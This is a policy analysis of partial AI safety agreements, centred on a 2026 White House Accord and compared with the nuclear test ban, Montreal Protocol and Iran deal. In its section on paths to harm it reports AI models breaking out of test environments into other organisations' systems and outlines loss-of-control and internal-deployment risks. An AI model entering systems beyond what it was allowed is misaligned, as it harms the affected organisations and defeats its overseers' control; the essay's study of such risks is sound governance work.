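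Several developments in AI look like displacement, though other causes could explain them. American export controls may have pushed Chinese labs towards copying American models' answers, but copying would be a cheap way to catch up even without the controls. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model could encourage it to keep its strongest models for internal use, but Anthropic may have had other reasons for not releasing Model 2. The Pentagon's move away from Claude is a clearer case, though the department may not have used another company's model for the purposes Anthropic had forbidden.

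### Assessing the White House Accord

Someone who wants to judge a partial agreement before its results are clear could take five steps:

1. Estimate what each party would do without the agreement, from its past conduct, the laws that bind it and the behaviour of similar companies that did not sign.
2. List the main ways in which serious harm could happen.
3. Mark which of them the agreement covers, and what it requires in each case.
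4. Estimate leakage.
5. Write down in advance what one would expect to observe if the agreement were failing, and by when.

All four measures in the White House Accord of September 2026 concern how a company governs itself. Stelling et al. and the Future of Life Institute had both graded companies' governance before the accord, so their results provide a rough baseline.

| Signatory | Governance score, Stelling and colleagues | Governance grade, Future of Life Institute | Relevant steps before the accord |
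|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | Had announced a permanent place for outside evaluators |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | Had a board committee that could delay releases, and a pilot with outside evaluators |
| Nvidia | 23% | Not graded | Had published a safety framework |
| xAI | 16% | F | Had signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | Had let METR examine internal models, but refused the EU's Code |
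| Google | 12% | C− | Had let METR examine internal models, and signed the EU's Code |

The accord could therefore have the most effect at xAI and Meta, and perhaps at Nvidia. It probably adds little at Anthropic or OpenAI, whose later arrangements with outside evaluators grew out of these earlier steps.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so they are a useful comparison. Stelling and colleagues scored Microsoft at 25% and Amazon at 21% for governance, close to the signatories' average of 25%. If the signatories strengthen their audits and board oversight much more than these two over the next year, the accord may be part of the reason. Two companies are a very small comparison group, but they face many of the same outside pressures as the signatories, including the EU's new power to fine developers.

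The accord covers the main paths to harm unevenly.

| Path to harm | What the accord asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A customer gets help with a pathogen or a cyberattack | Monitoring of these risks, and an outside check on the controls | Whether the company must withhold a model if the controls are too weak |
| A model breaks into outside systems | Steps to stop models hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | How to test for this, and what must follow a breach |
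| AI speeds up AI research until people lose control | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment | Any limit on pace |
| Someone steals the weights | Nothing specific | How secure the weights must be |
| A developer outside the accord causes the harm | Nothing | The whole risk |

The provision on hacking addresses a danger that has already appeared. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems from test environments. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

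The accord sets no common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so auditors will have trouble deciding whether a company's controls are good enough. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a reviewer must first turn broad commitments into something measurable, such as a list of specific controls like those auditors check in finance. Until the signatories agree on such a list, two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same company.

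Leakage is probably low for now because the accord doesn't force anyone to delay or give up a model. It would rise if audits began to block releases, since companies might use more models internally and customers might turn to developers outside the accord.

These estimates can be combined in a simple formula:

reduction in risk = *R* × *s* × *c* × *b* × *e* × (1 − *L*)

*R* is the yearly chance of catastrophe without the accord, and *s* is the signatories' share of that risk. Within the signatories' share, *c* is the fraction that arises through paths the accord covers, and *b* is the fraction of this covered risk at companies that change their behaviour because of the accord. The change cuts the covered risk at those companies by a fraction *e*, and *L* is leakage.

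Suppose *R* is 10%, *s* 0.8, *c* 0.6, *b* 0.5, *e* 0.2 and *L* 0.1. The agreement would then lower the yearly risk by about 0.43 percentage points, from 10% to just under 9.6%. If auditors could block releases, *e* might rise to 0.6 and *L* to 0.3. The reduction would then be about one percentage point, even though more of the danger would move elsewhere. But if every signatory would have taken the same steps anyway, *b* is zero and the agreement has no benefit, however well the companies comply.

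Nobody can confirm such an estimate by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. In the first example, the chance of a year without one is 90% without the accord and 90.4% with it, so a year without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the accord lowers risk. Other signs could show much sooner that the accord was failing, and it would be reasonable to check for the following ones by 29 September 2027, a year after the signing.

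| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A signatory has no outside auditor or independent board committee | It has not complied |
| No audit at Meta, xAI or Nvidia has led to a new safeguard or a delayed release | The accord has probably not changed much there |
| Models break into outside systems as often as before, for the same amount of testing | This risk has not fallen |
| Companies use more of their strongest models internally, where auditors do not examine them | The danger has moved |

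Recording who noticed each breach first would be more informative than counting reported incidents. If developers increasingly caught breaches before the victims did, their monitoring would probably be improving. The number of reported incidents would be a poor measure because better monitoring finds more of them and could raise the count even as models became safer.

Outsiders may be unable to make most of these observations. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the company does not have to publish what they find. Trump has talked about a committee of roughly ten members to oversee the sector, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. If this committee could see the audit reports, it could compare the companies and publish the results without revealing their secrets.

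## Do partial agreements lead to full ones or replace them?

Amodei called the White House Accord "a start", which implies that stricter terms should follow. People who favour a weak first agreement expect it to make a stricter one easier, because officials on each side get to know one another, inspectors gain experience, and a company that has already let auditors in has less to fear from a law requiring audits. Critics expect a weak agreement to make a stricter one harder. In their view, it lets leaders announce that they have dealt with a problem, the public loses interest, and the danger grows in whatever the agreement does not cover.

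Earlier agreements on nuclear tests, the ozone layer and Iran's uranium all began as partial limits but had very different outcomes. Three well-known cases cannot show how often partial agreements lead to full ones, but they help explain why some do.

### The nuclear test ban

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and the fallout spread around the world. In 1954 an American test contaminated inhabited islands in the Pacific and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The share of Americans who wanted a test ban rose from 20% that year to 63% in 1957.

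The three governments discussed a ban on all tests but could not agree on inspections. Instruments of the time could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans and British wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. According to the Arms Control Association, Soviet leaders deeply suspected that inspectors would spy. In 1961 the Americans and British asked for 20 inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. By early 1963 the Americans and British were asking for seven and the Soviets were offering three. In April the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew that offer.

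The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors, and finished the treaty in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. President John F. Kennedy called the treaty "an important first step" in a speech quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2013).

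According to Medalia's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009), the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty would cause "euphoria" and lead the United States to drop its guard. They made their support conditional on an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, which Kennedy promised. The United States conducted 268 tests in the ten years to 1962 and 385 in the next ten. Soviet tests fell from 218 to 157, but the combined total rose by 12%. In 1971 a Pentagon official said that without the underground tests, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only a fraction as effective.

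The partial treaty did not displace a full ban in 1963, because no full ban was on offer. The State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* records that the Joint Chiefs considered a full ban without adequate on-site checks incompatible with national security, and Khrushchev had ruled such checks out. The treaty may have made a full ban harder to reach later, because it greatly reduced the fallout that had turned the public against testing. Governments came close to a full ban in the late 1970s but disagreed again about verification. In 1991 other members tried to extend the 1963 treaty to underground tests, but the United States, which had a veto over amendments, refused.

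The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, 33 years after the partial treaty. By then the Cold War was over, and the United States had stopped testing and set up a programme to maintain its weapons without tests. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States and China, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

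Even so, states have carried out fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before then. That restraint now looks weaker. WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that Trump accused Russia and China of testing in late 2025 and said he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would test only if the United States did so first.

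### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, went from a partial restriction to a full one within three years. Governments signed it in September 1987 and promised to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. These chemicals, common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. They stay in the air for decades, so a 50% cut would have slowed their build-up without stopping it. In London in 1990, members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, with more time for developing countries, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

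American companies that made or used CFCs formed a lobby group in 1980 to oppose regulation, and DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 the lobby group accepted international limits, partly because American rules looked likely anyway and a treaty would bind foreign competitors too. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The promised cut had guaranteed a market for substitutes, and a company that had invested in them stood to gain from a ban on CFCs.

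New evidence also pushed governments to act. Just after the signing, an expedition to Antarctica linked CFCs to the hole in the ozone layer, and some governments might have banned CFCs without any treaty. But the protocol gave governments a quick way to respond. It required a scientific review by 1990 and at least every four years after that. A two-thirds majority of members, representing at least half of all members' consumption of the listed chemicals, could tighten the limits on those chemicals, and the change bound every member without a new ratification.

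The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a company could not escape the limits by moving to a non-member country and exporting from there. China and India stayed out until members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members agreed to phase those down under the same treaty.

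### The Iran nuclear deal

European negotiators first sought a full restriction, under which Iran would have no centrifuges for enriching uranium. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, if enriched further, be used in bombs. In 2005 the negotiators therefore turned down an Iranian offer that would have started with about 3,000 centrifuges. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000.

The 2015 deal between Iran and six major powers allowed Iran to enrich uranium within limits. Iran cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100 and agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, while weapons typically need about 90%. In return, it received sanctions relief. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to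 the limits.

Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Republicans had long called it too weak, according to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*, and they had a reasonable complaint about its expiry dates, because without a later agreement Iran could eventually have enriched as much uranium as it liked. But leaving the deal led Iran to exceed the limits sooner. It began to do so in 2019, and it later had around 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Mint's *‘Intentions are not enough…’*.

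The Media Line's *IAEA Deputy Holds Talks in Tehran* reports that Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and that Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with inspectors. A wider war followed in February 2026. Business Today's *Gulf states plan multipronged peace deal* reports that Iran was still refusing to readmit inspectors in October.

American demands have moved back towards a partial limit. In February 2026 the United States wanted a permanent end to enrichment, which Iran's foreign minister said "can never be accepted" (The National, *Araghchi insists Iran's right to nuclear enrichment is non-negotiable*, 2026). By June the Americans were asking for a suspension of at least 20 years and Iran was offering 10, according to i24NEWS's *US and Iran discuss nuclear issues as negotiations remain in flux*. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to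 allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, relays a Saudi channel's claim, based on unnamed sources, that Washington would now accept enrichment to 3.67%. If the claim is right, the United States has returned to the 2015 figure eight years after rejecting it.

### Why the three ended differently

| | Test ban | Montreal Protocol | Iran deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute for what the agreement limited | Underground tests, which kept weapons development going | Other chemicals, which removed the need for CFCs | Imported fuel, which Iran did not accept as a replacement |
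| Cost of staying out or leaving | Little beyond criticism | Restricted trade | Sanctions for Iran, almost none for the United States |
| How members could tighten it | By amendment, with a veto for each of the three founders | By a two-thirds vote for listed chemicals | Only through a new deal |
| Domestic politics | Military leaders demanded more underground tests | The largest producer came to support a ban | The next American president opposed the deal |
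| Result | Full treaty after 33 years, not in force | Phase-out agreed after three years | Collapse |

The substitutes probably mattered most. A company that could sell a different refrigerant had little reason to defend CFCs. Underground testing was a less helpful substitute because it let governments comply with the treaty while improving their weapons. The end of the Cold War and the American programme to maintain weapons without tests made a full ban easier to accept, but both came three decades after the treaty.

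The Iran deal's main penalty also applied only to Iran. Any major power still in the deal could restore United Nations sanctions if Iran cheated, and no other power could veto the move. Iran had no comparable way to punish the United States for leaving.

How closely AI resembles each case depends on the capability. Very few paying customers need help with pathogens, so a model that refuses to give it is a close substitute for one that does not. Developers could therefore accept stricter limits on this capability at modest cost, as chemical companies did. Automated AI research is more like weapons testing, because developers want the capability itself and have no substitute for it.

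Models that companies keep for internal use could also be the equivalent of underground tests. If a rule on public releases prevented most of the misuse that voters notice, the public would have less reason to demand a limit on development, even if development had become the greater danger.

### MIRI's staged path to a halt

In an appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which governments might reach a full halt. They call the sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

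1. The United States and China rule out certain uses of AI, promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways of checking what chips are doing.
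4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment and on the social and political problems of superintelligence.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence safely.

The two governments have started on parts of the first two stages. They made a joint statement on nuclear weapons in 2024 and agreed on an incident channel and a regular dialogue in September 2026. They have not agreed to exchange yearly reports or to announce training runs.

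The hardest step comes after the second stage, when governments would move from sharing information to banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that many existing models exceed. The sequence has no equivalent of Montreal's 50% cut, such as a cap near the present level that falls over time. It also sets no dates, and no stage automatically starts the next. Delay would be harmful because, if training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a twenty-seventh in three years, the time Montreal's members took to move from a cut to a phase-out.

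The AI Futures Project's Plan A allows more development before the pause. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The early agreement would give them six years to prepare for the pause. But the plan should tie the pause to the capability rather than the year, since AI could reach that level well before 2035. Gan adds that any such agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. If governments move through partial agreements too slowly, a full one may no longer work.

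### When only the cautious join

A halt that only some countries join could be worse than it looks. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, warns that the most responsible developers would slow down "while the reckless race ahead". Researchers might move to countries outside the agreement, and companies there could undercut those that pay for safety and monitoring. That would give companies elsewhere a reason to lobby against joining. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

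MIRI's team nevertheless concludes that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker", provided that members control the supply of advanced chips. Countries outside the agreement could not easily replace their chips as they wore out and became obsolete. Members would share computing clusters for approved uses, help poorer countries with the costs and ban imports of AI services from outside. This conclusion depends on China joining, because a rival Chinese chip industry would take away much of the coalition's power over other countries.

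The warning is about agreements with too few members, so it applies less to a weak agreement that every leading developer signs. But a vague promise can have a similar effect, because a careful company may read "robust internal control" strictly and delay a model while a careless one reads it loosely and releases its own.

### The case for small agreements

Many people who want strict limits would still sign a weak agreement now, because they see no prospect of a strong one. Senator Warner, for example, lowered his aims to what he thought Congress could pass soon. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that starts with measures governments can already carry out and leaves room to change them as research advances.

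Iran's history supports this view, since negotiators who held out for zero enrichment in 2005 later had to bargain over a much larger programme. The ozone agreement also supports it, because governments already had a forum and a voting rule when the evidence became stronger. For AI, a serious accident might have the same effect as that stronger evidence, and the companies' calls for slower development in September 2026 followed the Hugging Face breach.

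The test ban is a reason to be careful about what supporters concede to get a first agreement. Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs by promising more underground testing, which the treaty allowed. Supporters of an AI agreement would repeat that bargain if, for example, they got Congress to require safety audits by agreeing to bar states from passing stricter laws.

The White House Accord has not yet reduced the pressure for stronger rules. In the two months after the signing, Amodei outlined a law with a mandatory waiting period, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on capability, and Casar called for a ban on self-improving AI. But two months is a short time, and none of these proposals has become law.

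### Clauses that make tightening more likely

Negotiators can improve the odds by writing the path to stricter limits into the first agreement.

**Review dates** force members to reconsider their limits even if nobody wants to raise the subject, but they achieve little without a practical way to make changes. NPT members meet every five years to review the treaty and have never amended it. The MIRI draft calls for a review every three years. In urgent cases, it also lets its technical body change the compute thresholds immediately for 30 days unless the governing council objects. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review call for reconsidering such thresholds every year or even every couple of months.

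**Triggers tied to measured capability** apply a stricter rule automatically when a model passes an agreed test. Members can agree on the rule before anyone knows whose model will pass first. But a developer can remove a trigger it set for itself. As its models grew more capable, Anthropic removed its own commitment to pause. A trigger would be harder to remove if it were in a law or treaty that no single developer can rewrite.

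**Entry-into-force conditions** assure each party that it will not be bound alone. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The comprehensive test ban needs ratification by 44 named states, which gives each of them a veto. The partial test ban narrowly avoided this problem. A Soviet draft required France's signature, the American negotiator had that condition removed, and France then refused to join.

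An AI treaty would need more than a share of the world's computing power as its condition for entering into force. Leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, or 94% of the two countries' combined total, so a two-thirds rule could bring a treaty into force without China. Negotiators would probably have to name both countries as required members and set a share for everyone else.

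**Members-only benefits** give a reluctant party a reason to stay when the terms become stricter. In the model of modest targets, raising the demands drives some members out, so the benefits have to grow with the obligations. The benefits also have to be reliable. Iran, for example, lost its relief from American sanctions while inspectors were still confirming its compliance.

Current AI agreements contain few of these clauses.

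| Agreement | Review date | Capability trigger | Entry-into-force condition | Benefit for members only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | None after the 2025 deadline for safety frameworks | Yes, but each company sets its own | None | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yearly review of the forbidden uses; regulators can revise the compute threshold | Partly: a compute threshold in the Act, and companies' own risk levels under the Code | None | Signing the Code makes it easier to show compliance |
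| White House Accord (2026) | Regular meetings on standards, with no date for stricter terms | None | None | None |
| Paris Call (2026) | None | None | None | Possibly warnings from other signatories |
| US–China incident channel (2026) | Regular dialogue | None | None | Direct warnings from the other government |

The European rules come closest to Montreal's design, because a regulator can change the compute threshold without negotiating a new law. But a regulator under pressure from industry could raise the threshold instead of lowering it.

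The White House Accord would be fairly easy to improve. At their regular meetings, the signatories could set a date by which each would promise to withhold any model whose controls had failed an outside audit. If competition law made them wary of such a promise, Congress could write the date and the duty into law, but that would take a bill of the kind senators blocked in September.
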